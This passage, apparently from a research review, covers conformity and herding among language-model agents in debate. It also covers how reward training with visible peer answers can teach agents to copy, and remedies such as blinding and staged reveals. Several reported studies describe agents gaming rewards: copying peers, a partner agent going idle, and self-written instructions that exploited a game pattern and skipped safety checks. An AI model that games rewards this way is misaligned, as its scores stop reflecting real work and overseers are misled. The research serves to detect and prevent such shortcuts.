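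Wynn and colleagues then promised each agent a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximize its total. Harmful flips did not become significantly less common, and in many cases became more common. The researchers report the effect on flips but not on the group's accuracy.

An agent scored on correctness can still gain by following its peers. In the bill example, it should give up its own signal when two blind peers both contradict it. Signals are right 70 percent of the time, so both peers will be wrong in 9 percent of the cases where the agent's signal is right, and both will be right in 49 percent of the cases where it is wrong. An agent that maximizes its payoff will therefore switch from a right answer to a wrong one (a harmful flip) on 6.3 percent of all questions and from a wrong answer to a right one (a correction) on 14.7 percent. Some harmful flips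 are expected even when agents update sensibly, but corrections should outnumber them by seven to three. In the debates with the ordinary prompt, harmful flips were more common than corrections, which suggests that the agents followed their peers more than was good for their own scores.

The payoff test is still weak evidence about incentives because the payoff was only an instruction in the prompt. The models gained nothing from right answers and were not trained on their scores. Training on scores could make a model copy less or, in some setups, more. The prompts also differed in how they told agents to use each other's work. The ordinary one told them to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", while the payoff version told them to analyze their own solution and the others'. None of the three models is newer than 2024.

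### How many changes are due to peers?

Language models often change their answers when asked to think again, so counting changed answers can overstate peers' influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then selected 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed, giving 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

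In every case, the researchers asked the agent for a new answer under three separate conditions, each time starting from its blind answer. The agent reconsidered alone, saw only its peers' answers, or saw those answers with the reasoning behind them. If the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, the researchers counted the change as spontaneous. If it kept its blind answer alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, they attributed the switch to those answers. They attributed a switch to peer reasoning only if the agent had kept its blind answer in both other conditions.

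| When the agent changed its answer | Share of all cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In another 32 percent of cases the agent never changed its answer, and 3 percent fit none of these categories. Spontaneous changes were therefore more common than changes due to peers. Agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing bare peer answers, but in 55 percent of those cases they had also changed when reconsidering alone. Only 960 met the researchers' definition of following a peer.

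Even 960 may be too many, because GPT-4o does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. The researchers sent each question in GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, three times with identical prompts, and pairs of answers differed 22 percent of the time. An agent that kept its answer when working alone might have changed it on another try, so some of the switches to a peer's answer may be due to chance. The wording of the prompt also affects how often agents change their answers. On the same test, they changed 16.7 percent of answers when told to "reconsider" and 8.8 percent when told to answer again.

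A model may also react to a wrong answer in its prompt whether or not a peer gave it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six open-weight models the usual wrong answers without saying who had given them. Most of the apparent conformity remained, so making peers anonymous is unlikely to prevent much copying if their answers stay visible.

Reading peers' reasoning did help the average GPT-4o agent. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 36.9 percent blind, 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone and 45.9 percent after reading the peers' reasoning. But debate did not make the group more accurate than reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2 percent of the time when blind and 77.35 percent of the time after either reconsidering alone or full debate. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 majority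 votes and made another 107 wrong. It also used 57 percent more tokens, the fragments of text that determine what a model costs to run. In the fault-finding study, too, agents' own votes improved far more than the group's verdict.

### Revising alone, or after reading irrelevant text

Peers' messages also make a prompt longer, which can confuse a model regardless of their content. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) controlled for this in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model. Each copy first answered without seeing the others' answers, then revised twice before a vote. In the debates, every agent read the reasoning of its nine peers. In one control, agents saw only their own previous answer. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt long without adding anything about the question.

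| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Team, debating | Team, reading irrelevant reasoning | Team, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Academic questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Academic questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
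| Academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama could be chance, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In mathematics, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy compared with a single attempt, but revising alone raised it slightly more.

The controls also show that debate can fail without copying. In mathematics, Ministral's accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower when it debated than when it revised alone, and irrelevant reasoning by itself lowered its accuracy by 17 points. Its agents also agreed less after debating, with 42 percent of the team giving the most common answer, compared with 55 percent after revising alone. Peer messages seem to have distracted the model more than they persuaded it. Qwen's results fit the pattern expected from herding. After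 debate, 84 percent of the team agreed, compared with 73 percent after revising alone, and the team's vote was less accurate.

In mathematics, Qwen did best after reading reasoning about unrelated problems, which helped it more than reasoning about the actual question did. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning was coherent and may have contained useful methods, so the control is not pure noise.

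### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Live debates leave the mix of right and wrong peers to chance. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* controlled it by writing the peers' messages. Four open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answered 2,500 questions and then saw answers without reasons from six simulated peers. Either all six peers were right, all six were wrong, or three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

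| Model | Right answers abandoned, split peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, split peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

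Compared with split peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful flips by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of corrections by only 18.8. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the right answer was already the most popular one among split peers, so models that started out wrong were already getting fairly good advice. With unanimous peers, the rates were 62.9 percent for harmful flips and 51.5 percent for corrections. Qwen followed nearly every unanimous group, right or wrong. The other three models were still easier to mislead than to correct, but that could be partly because the questions a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder.

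*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found about 2.2 times as many harmful flips when peers were unanimously wrong as when they were mixed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that every model they tested conformed to the majority to some extent, whether or not its first answer had been correct.

In the GPT-4o debates, by contrast, seeing only their peers' answers led agents to make slightly more corrections than harmful flips. One reason is that agents with the right answer usually had a peer who agreed with them. Of the 1,466 agents that started out right and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, just over half had three of their four peers agreeing with them, and only 6 percent of those made a harmful flip after seeing the peers' answers. Another 98 had no peer who agreed, and 68 percent of those gave up the right answer, rising to 96 percent when they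 could also read the peers' reasoning. GPT-4o agents without support were also easier to mislead than to correct. Among wrong agents with no support but at least one correct peer, 60 percent changed to the right answer after seeing only the peers' answers, and 76 percent did when they could also read the reasoning.

Hao and colleagues then gave 250 GPT-4o agents that had started out wrong four constructed peer answers each. The share that ended up right depended heavily on how many of the four were correct:

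| Correct peers out of four | Agents that ended up right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer seldom persuaded anyone when three others agreed on a wrong answer. This split is especially likely among agents that share their errors. In the live debates, 49 percent of the agents that started out wrong and held firm alone had no correct peer, and only 11 percent faced a correct majority.

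Wrong peers can also make a group's errors more alike without changing any individual score. In the experiment with six simulated peers, when all six gave the same wrong answer, models whose initial answer was also wrong switched to the peers' answer 57 percent of the time.

Prompting models to think harder made them less likely to switch to their peers' answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When peers were unanimously wrong, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful flips (switches from a right answer to a wrong one) from 63.9 to 36.5 percent of cases, but the models also accepted fewer corrections. When models reflected once more before settling on an answer, harmful flips fell to 41.2 percent, while corrections from unanimous right peers fell from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. When Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to follow peers to be more independent,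 harmful flips and corrections both declined, and accuracy did not detectably change.

### Herding over hundreds of choices

In all of these experiments, agents saw a handful of peer answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer sequences by adapting Music Lab, an experiment with people that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest were split into several separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Early leads tended to grow, and a song's popularity varied from world to world.

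Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models, one at a time, on 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently. In the weak-influence condition, eight separate groups of 720 agents, called worlds, saw running recommendation counts. In the strong-influence condition, eight more worlds also saw running counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first.

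To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in a world with visible counts, p, with its share when agents chose independently, q. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all songs, which is zero if the shares are identical. If one song's share rose from 2 to 20 percent and all the others shrank in proportion, the divergence would be about 0.30. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

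Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation just missed statistical significance.

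Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' song recommendations predicted later popularity better than the independent agents' choices did. People in the original experiment partly corrected these effects. In 15 of their 16 worlds, choices were closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the sequence than in the first. The models' choices moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. Even models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves, although they might have over a longer sequence.

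The experiment shows that models are susceptible to other agents' choices. It does not show whether this makes them less accurate or whether scoring them would help, because there was no correct choice of song and nobody scored the agents. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked, whereas each model had to choose exactly four. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model had the same songs and task. Herding declined when the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, so part of the effect probably came from agents using popularity to choose which songs to read.

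### Where exchange helps, and what newer models change

Debate raised the group's accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations that Wynn and colleagues tested. A group with one copy of each model improved from 57.8 to 63.4 percent on MMLU and from 86.8 to 90.2 percent in mathematics. GPT-4o-mini was by far the strongest member but had only one vote in three, so when both others disagreed with it, its answer could win only if it persuaded them. GPT-4o-mini alone still did better than the group, scoring 82.6 percent on MMLU and 93.2 percent in mathematics. Debate made a group of GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Mistral less accurate on all three tests.

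*One Axis, No Brake* cites other work in which debate recovered when the agents gave diverse answers and updated according to well-calibrated confidence, or when the group included people. Either condition makes it more likely that one member knows something the others do not.

Newer models disagree less often, so debate has fewer answers to change. Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. Five copies of DeepSeek disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and five copies of Qwen on 337, compared with more than 1,000 for GPT-4o. When copies did disagree, the newer models were not consistently more independent. Among agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, about 22 percent of DeepSeek's and 39 percent of Qwen's switched to a peer's answer after seeing the bare answers, versus 29 percent of GPT-4o's. For both newer models,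 corrections and harmful flips were almost equally common.

The researchers also showed all three models a single peer's wrong answer, presented in four ways:

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted the answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
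| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o's rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which it had already appeared easy to mislead. A fairer comparison had GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus each face a three-to-one wrong majority in about 14,000 cases. Qwen was only 2.1 percentage points less likely to abandon a right answer. The differences within each column are more informative. Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, so DeepSeek seems to have distinguished empty text from an argument. But all three models adopted the wrong answer more often after a plausible wrong argument than after empty text.

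Hashemi and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, which found that measures against conformity usually also made models less receptive to correct peers. Reasoning improved both resistance to incorrect peers and receptivity to correct ones on MMLU questions that a model could work out for itself. The trade-off remained on GPQA and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. One would expect this if reasoning helps a model check a peer's answer but cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

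## Can training with access to peers' answers teach copying?

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas promising it points in a prompt does not. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the rewarded attempts. If the prompts include peers' answers, the model can earn the reward by copying them.

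### How a reward for right answers can favor copying

Suppose an agent can solve 60 percent of its training problems by itself, and the majority answer among the peers it can see is right on 75 percent. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent copies the majority with probability c and otherwise works out its own answer, its expected reward is 0.60 + 0.15c. This reward rises with c, so training makes copying more common.

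Copying the majority and solving the problem earn the same reward when the agent's own answer and the majority's are both right or both wrong. If the agent's successes are unrelated to the majority's, this happens on 55 percent of problems, with both right on 45 percent and both wrong on 10 percent. In practice it happens more often, because some problems are easy for everyone.

When relying on peers and solving from scratch earn the same reward, another factor, such as answer length, can determine which habit a model learns. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found that a small model used about 10,200 tokens to solve a mathematics competition problem from scratch, but only 2,800 to produce an answer after reading eight candidate solutions. If a developer penalizes long answers, the penalty works like the cost of getting a signal in the bill example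 and favors relying on peers whenever the rewards are otherwise equal.

The agent could do better than copying by working out its own answer, comparing it with the majority's and choosing the right one. This strategy would earn up to 0.90, but the agent has to discover it first, and an agent that nearly always copies seldom tries anything else. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training changes the odds of copying at a speed proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the probability that the agent copies. That is 0.25 when the agent copies half the time, but only about 0.01 when it copies 99 percent of the time. The agent could therefore keep copying long after copying has stopped improving its reward.

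### Why copying undermines itself

Copying is beneficial only while others learn for themselves. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model of a population in a changing environment. Some individuals put effort into learning the right behavior themselves. The rest avoid that effort by copying a random member of the previous generation, but what they copy may be out of date.

Suppose learners are right 90 percent of the time and learning deducts 0.20 from their payoff, leaving a net payoff of 0.70. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and all earlier behavior becomes wrong. The first copier is right 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and avoids the deduction, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers. Once 61 percent of the population copies, copiers are right only 70 percent of the time and do no better than learners.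 Everyone's payoff is then 0.70, the same as without copying, but the population's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 78 percent. The population gains from copying only if individuals are selective about it, for example by copying only when they can't work out the answer themselves.

Copying loses its advantage in a similar way during training, even though answers to training problems don't go out of date. Suppose an agent that is right 70 percent of the time can see the answers of five peers. Some peers solve the problem themselves with the same accuracy, and the others repeat the majority answer of those solvers.

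| Peers that solve the problem | Accuracy if the agent copies the majority | Accuracy if it solves the problem itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0 (all guess the same answer) | 50% | 70% |

This limits copying only if the peers are also being trained, so that their answers get worse as they learn to copy. Zhao and colleagues instead generated the visible solutions in advance with a fixed model, which is simpler and makes experiments easier to interpret. But in that setup, copying earns as much reward at the end of training as at the start. The damage would appear later, when someone runs several copies of the trained agent together and they see one another's answers.

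Even when the peers are in training, the limit may come too late. Rogers's individuals switch to copying one by one, but when agents share one set of weights, training that makes one of them more likely to copy does the same to all of them. As they copy more, they also get less practice solving problems, so the 70 percent in the right-hand column may not hold.

### A partner that stopped contributing

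Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that training produced something close to copying in a pair of cooperating agents. They studied ReMA, an existing method in which two agents take turns, one planning how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carrying out the reasoning. Both agents are the same model with different prompts. If the final answer is right, ReMA gives every turn the same credit.

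The reasoning agent often left its turns blank, or summarised or copied the planner's text, and the planner ended up doing almost all the work. The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at the start of training and then fell almost to zero.

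On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent after. The difference is only three problems, so it shows that training failed to help on this test, not that it did harm. Prompting the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 percent. Training raised the average over seven tests from 50.2 to 52.0 percent, but the same model trained to work alone averaged 55.1 percent.

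Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If two attempts start identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter attempt gets twice the weight. Training then favors the shorter attempt unless the longer one's update is at least twice as large before the division. Attempts with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter early in training, so they got more reinforcement. The division also makes training discourage a short failure more than a long one, although Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite.

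To remedy this, the researchers removed the division and added a bonus for turns that influenced the next one, averaged over similar turns in other attempts (an idea they relate to Shapley values). They also taught the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded it when restarting made a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

| Model and test | Pair, untrained | Pair, ReMA training | One agent, trained alone | Pair, revised training |
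|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH500 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 78.6% |
| 7B, average of seven tests | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| 14B, MATH500 | 78.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| 14B, average of seven tests | 55.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 78.4 percent instead of 78.6 for the 7B model. Under the revised training, both agents' influence grew. Removing the division by turns explains only part of the improvement. On a test of Olympiad problems, the 7B pair's accuracy fell from 52.3 to 47.9 percent when the researchers put the division back, and to 45.3 percent when they left out the influence bonus instead.

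Both agents received the same reward, so this is only indirect evidence about individual scoring. An agent that wrote nothing still got full marks whenever its partner succeeded. Under individual scoring, a blank answer would get no marks, but a copied correct answer would get as many as one the agent had worked out itself. The remedy might not carry over either, because it rewards an agent for influencing its partner, whereas a copier's problem is that its own evidence doesn't affect its answer.

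Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, found that the choice of training questions can have a similar effect even when agents can't see one another's messages. In their setup, each speaker saw one image of a scene and described it in a message. A listener then answered a question using only these messages. The speakers shared a reward based on the listener's answer, adjusted for how much each message had contributed.

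Training only on questions that required at least one image raised the system's accuracy on such questions from 28.7 to 35.2 percent. When the researchers added questions that a model could answer without seeing any image, accuracy on the questions that did need images was only 27.2 percent, and messages averaged 29 words instead of 108. Message length may explain part of the difference, since the longer messages exceeded the speakers' 60-word limit. But the result fits the calculation above. If the listener can answer without help, a careful description earns no more reward than a careless one, just as solving a problem earns no more than copying when the peers are already right.

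### Training with wrong majorities

If peers are usually right in training, a developer can add cases in which they are wrong. Zhao and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that read eight candidate solutions to a problem and then wrote its own answer. The reward was 1 if that answer was right and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept every training case in which the most common candidate answer was wrong and varied the number of cases in which it was right. They tested the model on four mathematics competitions.

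| Share of training cases with a right majority | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 45.7% |
| 9% | 46.4% |
| 17% | 45.9% |
| 33% | 46.5% |
| 73% (no filtering) | 43.0% |
| Model before training | 41.5% |
| Majority vote on the candidates | 42.4% |

Without filtering, the majority was right in about 73 percent of cases, close to the 75 percent in the example above. Training on this unfiltered set gained only 1.5 points, although it was the largest set. Training on a set where the majority was right in 33 percent of cases gained 5 points. Each competition had only 30 problems, so the small differences between the 5 percent and 33 percent sets mean little, but the 33 percent set beat the unfiltered one on all four competitions.

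The average scores alone don't show that the model trained without filtering was copying. It scored about the same as a majority vote, as one would expect if it had learned to follow the majority, but the untrained model also scored close to the vote.

Training only on problems where the majority answer was wrong hardly helped either. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewards becoming too rare, since the problems that most candidates get wrong are mostly hard. The model may instead have learned to reject whatever the majority said, which is also a shortcut.

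The trained model's advantage over majority voting was largest when the most common answer had few supporters. When most of the eight candidates agreed, the model did about as well as the vote, so there is little sign that it learned to overrule a large majority that was wrong. The candidates were samples from the model's own starting version, not answers from separately scored agents.

### Testing for a learned shortcut

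A rising score doesn't show how an agent is earning it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses a two-agent game to demonstrate one way to find out. Each agent must choose among several options with visible values, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can discover which one, by paying a fee and giving up a chance to earn a reward on its own task. The partner can then post a warning.

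Malenfant had models improve their own instructions over many games by reviewing their actions and scores, which changed their prompts but not their weights. With Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the rate at which agents paid for information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The agents no longer needed the information because the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one in these games, and their new instructions were to choose the second highest.

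Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the games. Success fell to 12.5 percent when the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the one with the lowest value. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1 and 100 percent of these games, respectively, so the changed games were not too hard.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show why scores in the original games were not enough to judge the instructions. Malenfant produced three sets of instructions for it, and all three reached 100 percent success in those games. The set that had agents pay for information every time also succeeded in every changed game. The other two sets, which had agents almost never pay, failed in the changed games just as Muse's did.

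The same method can detect copying. Here the regularity is that the visible majority is usually right, and a tester can break it by replacing the peers' answers with wrong ones. For the agent that solves 60 percent of problems and sees a majority that is right on 75 percent, the results should depend on what it has learned:

| What the agent has learned to do | Peers as in training | Peers hidden | Peers always wrong |
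|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem and ignore peers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy the majority | 75% | Depends on what it can still solve | 0% |
| Solve, compare and choose the better answer | Up to 90% | 60% | Up to 60% |

An agent that updates sensibly on its peers' answers will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, so a fall in accuracy when peers are wrong does not prove copying. Showing the agent wrong peer answers is a more informative test on problems it reliably solves alone, and the test should compare the agent before and after training. For example, suppose an agent follows wrong peers on 10 percent of these problems before training and 40 percent afterwards. If the same training with peers' answers hidden leaves the figure at 10 percent, seeing those answers during training taught the agent to copy.

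A direct test of individual scoring would train several agents with access to each other's answers and reward each only for its own right answers. Zhang and colleagues, Malenfant and Chaudhuri and Ghosh studied agents with a shared reward, while Zhao and colleagues rewarded a single agent that read ready-made solutions. These results make learned copying plausible under individual scoring, but they don't show how common or severe it would be.

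### Training that discourages copying

One remedy is to hide the peers' answers on a random share of training problems, so that the agent has to practise solving. Suppose the developer hides them half the time. An agent that always solves is right on 60 percent of problems, while one that solves when the answers are hidden and copies when they are visible is right on 67.5 percent. Random hiding therefore protects the agent's ability to solve problems, but training still rewards copying when the answers are visible.

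Mixing the two kinds of problem in training seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Zhao and colleagues also trained one model both to solve problems blind and to answer after reading candidate solutions. Its blind accuracy averaged 34.3 percent, compared with 33.0 before training and 34.5 for a model trained only to solve blind. With candidates visible, it averaged 45.7 percent, compared with 46.5 for the model trained only for that task.

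Hiding peers' answers throughout training may make agents worse at using them. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) had models produce 16 solutions to a problem, then repeatedly write new ones after reading random sets of four. A model trained only on problems without candidate solutions did worse at this than the untrained model on four of five tests. A model trained on a mixture of problems with and without candidate solutions beat the first trained model on all five tests and the untrained model on four. The study did not test for copying.

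In this procedure, individual accuracy rose while the group's range of answers narrowed, even without extra training. On a coding test, the average solution's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 56.7 percent over ten rounds, while the share of problems for which the group had at least one right solution fell by 6 to 8 percent. Scoring each solution on its own correctness gives no extra reward for preserving a right answer that only one agent has found.

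A developer can also replace the peers' answers with wrong ones in a share w of training cases. Copying then earns 0.75 × (1 − w), while solving still earns 0.60, so copying becomes the worse choice once w exceeds 20 percent. If the peers are normally right 95 percent of the time, w has to exceed 37 percent. But an agent that sees too many wrong answers in training may learn to ignore its peers even where they are right more often than it is. The wrong answers also have to resemble real mistakes, or the agent may just learn to spot the planted ones.

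Malenfant proposes training on matched cases that look identical to an agent but have different hidden facts, so that no rule based only on what is visible can succeed in all of them. In tests on five models, instructions developed this way kept agents paying for information even after the games changed, although the smaller open-weight models often failed to use what they learned. To apply the idea to copying, a developer could keep the peers' answers the same and change the problem. For example, three peers could answer "36" both when the question is 15 percent of 240 and when it is 15 percent of 260, where the right answer is 39. Copying gives the right answer only in the first case, so an agent rewarded only for getting both right would earn nothing by copying.

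The developer can also reward the blind answer separately. The agent answers before seeing its peers' answers, then revises, and the program scores both answers. Copying can't improve the blind score, so the agent still gains by learning to solve problems. Each reward should reinforce only the answer that earned it. If the developer applies the sum of the rewards to both answers, as ReMA applied one reward to every turn, a right answer copied during revision would also reinforce a wrong blind answer. Even with separate rewards, the agent may learn to copy when it revises, but the organiser will still have the agent's blind answer.

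## Do blinding and staged reveals keep answers independent?

An organiser who has collected blind answers can aggregate them whatever the agents do after seeing each other's answers. If five agents each have an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority of their blind answers is right 83.7 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent when the agents answer in turn and fall into cascades. The organiser still has to decide how long to hide the answers, what to show afterwards and which answers to score.

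### Five procedures

Permanent blinding is the simplest procedure. No agent ever sees another's answer, so every private signal reaches the organiser and every agent keeps its full incentive to look for one. But each agent stays right only 70 percent of the time and never finds out when a peer had a better answer, which matters if it has to act on its own.

A staged reveal avoids most of that drawback. The agents submit sealed answers, then see some or all of each other's answers and may revise their own. The organiser can aggregate the sealed answers while the agents act on their revised ones. But this takes two rounds, and agents may put little effort into a first answer they know they can replace.

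If agents arrive at different times, the organiser can choose to blind only the early ones. Suppose three of the five answer blind, and the other two see those three answers but not each other's. A late agent with a "fail" signal that sees two "pass" answers and one "fail" has evenly balanced evidence and tosses a coin, as in the cascade example. The majority of all five is then right 79.7 percent of the time. The late agents benefit from the early ones' signals, but their answers don't always reveal their own signals to the organiser.

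The organiser can also let agents share evidence but not conclusions. An agent that has talked to a senator's staff would pass on what they said without adding that the bill will pass. The others can then judge the evidence themselves, but they will all be exposed to any mistake in it. Suppose all five agents read a committee report that points to the right outcome 75 percent of the time. The report is more reliable than any agent's own signal, so all five follow it when the two conflict. Each agent's accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent, but the majority's falls from 83.7 to 75 percent, even though no agent has seen another's answer. Asking for probabilities would largely solve this, because the answers would still reflect the private signals and an organiser who had read the report could avoid counting it five times.

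Hiding who gave each answer stops agents from deferring to a well-known colleague. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) found that users of the earnings-forecasting site Estimize relied less on their own information when the forecasts they saw included those of influential users, who were no more accurate than anyone else. But agents can still copy anonymous answers, and language models still showed most of their conformity when wrong answers had no named speaker. Anonymity also makes it harder to tell an expert's answer from a novice's, or an original from a copy.

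| Procedure | Average accuracy of the agents' final answers | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent blinding | 70.0% | 83.7% |
| Sealed answers, then a reveal | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Three answer blind, two see those three answers | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| All read the same committee report, then vote blind | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| All answer in turn and see every earlier answer | 72.7% | 75.1% |

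Hiding names would change none of these figures, because the five agents are equally good. The staged reveal does best, but the table covers only the case where every agent has a signal before it answers. If signals take effort to get, the result depends on how the organiser scores the two answers.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a staged-reveal procedure called the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends the same questions to several experts, collects their answers privately, returns an anonymous summary and asks them to reconsider. After a few rounds, the coordinator usually takes the median or mean of the final answers.

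*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Between rounds, the coordinators mainly passed on data and considerations that the experts had asked for or raised, which was close to sharing evidence without conclusions. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 100 to little more than 2. Nobody could check the answer, so the trial couldn't show whether the experts also became more accurate.

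*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed later experiments. Delphi groups did better than the combined answers of people who had no contact in 12 studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and a count of wins doesn't show how much accuracy the groups gained.

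This is moderately good evidence that revision can improve a group's answer as well as its members' individual answers. It agrees with the results from decentralised networks, where the average improved because the more accurate people revised their answers less. A Delphi coordinator also has the blind answers from the first round, so they can compare the averages before and after revision without collecting more answers.

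### Hiding forecasts on Estimize

Users of Estimize forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share, gaining points for beating the Wall Street consensus and losing points for doing worse. They could normally open a page that showed other users' forecasts and the average. When the site hid this information from some users, the average of their forecasts was usually more accurate than the average from users who could see it.

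In records from 2012 to 2015, Da and Huang found that users who had looked at this page made more accurate individual forecasts. But for 59 percent of 2,127 earnings announcements, the average of the forecasts made without looking was closer to the actual earnings than the average of those made after looking. Users had chosen whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have been more likely to do so, so Da and Huang arranged an experiment with Estimize.

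In the second and third quarters of 2015, the researchers picked stocks at random and, for each stock, picked users at random to see a page that showed the Wall Street consensus but not other users' forecasts. As soon as a user submitted a blind forecast, the full page appeared and the user could revise. The researchers matched each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who had access to the full page, and dropped pairs whose forecasts were more than 24 hours apart. This left 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

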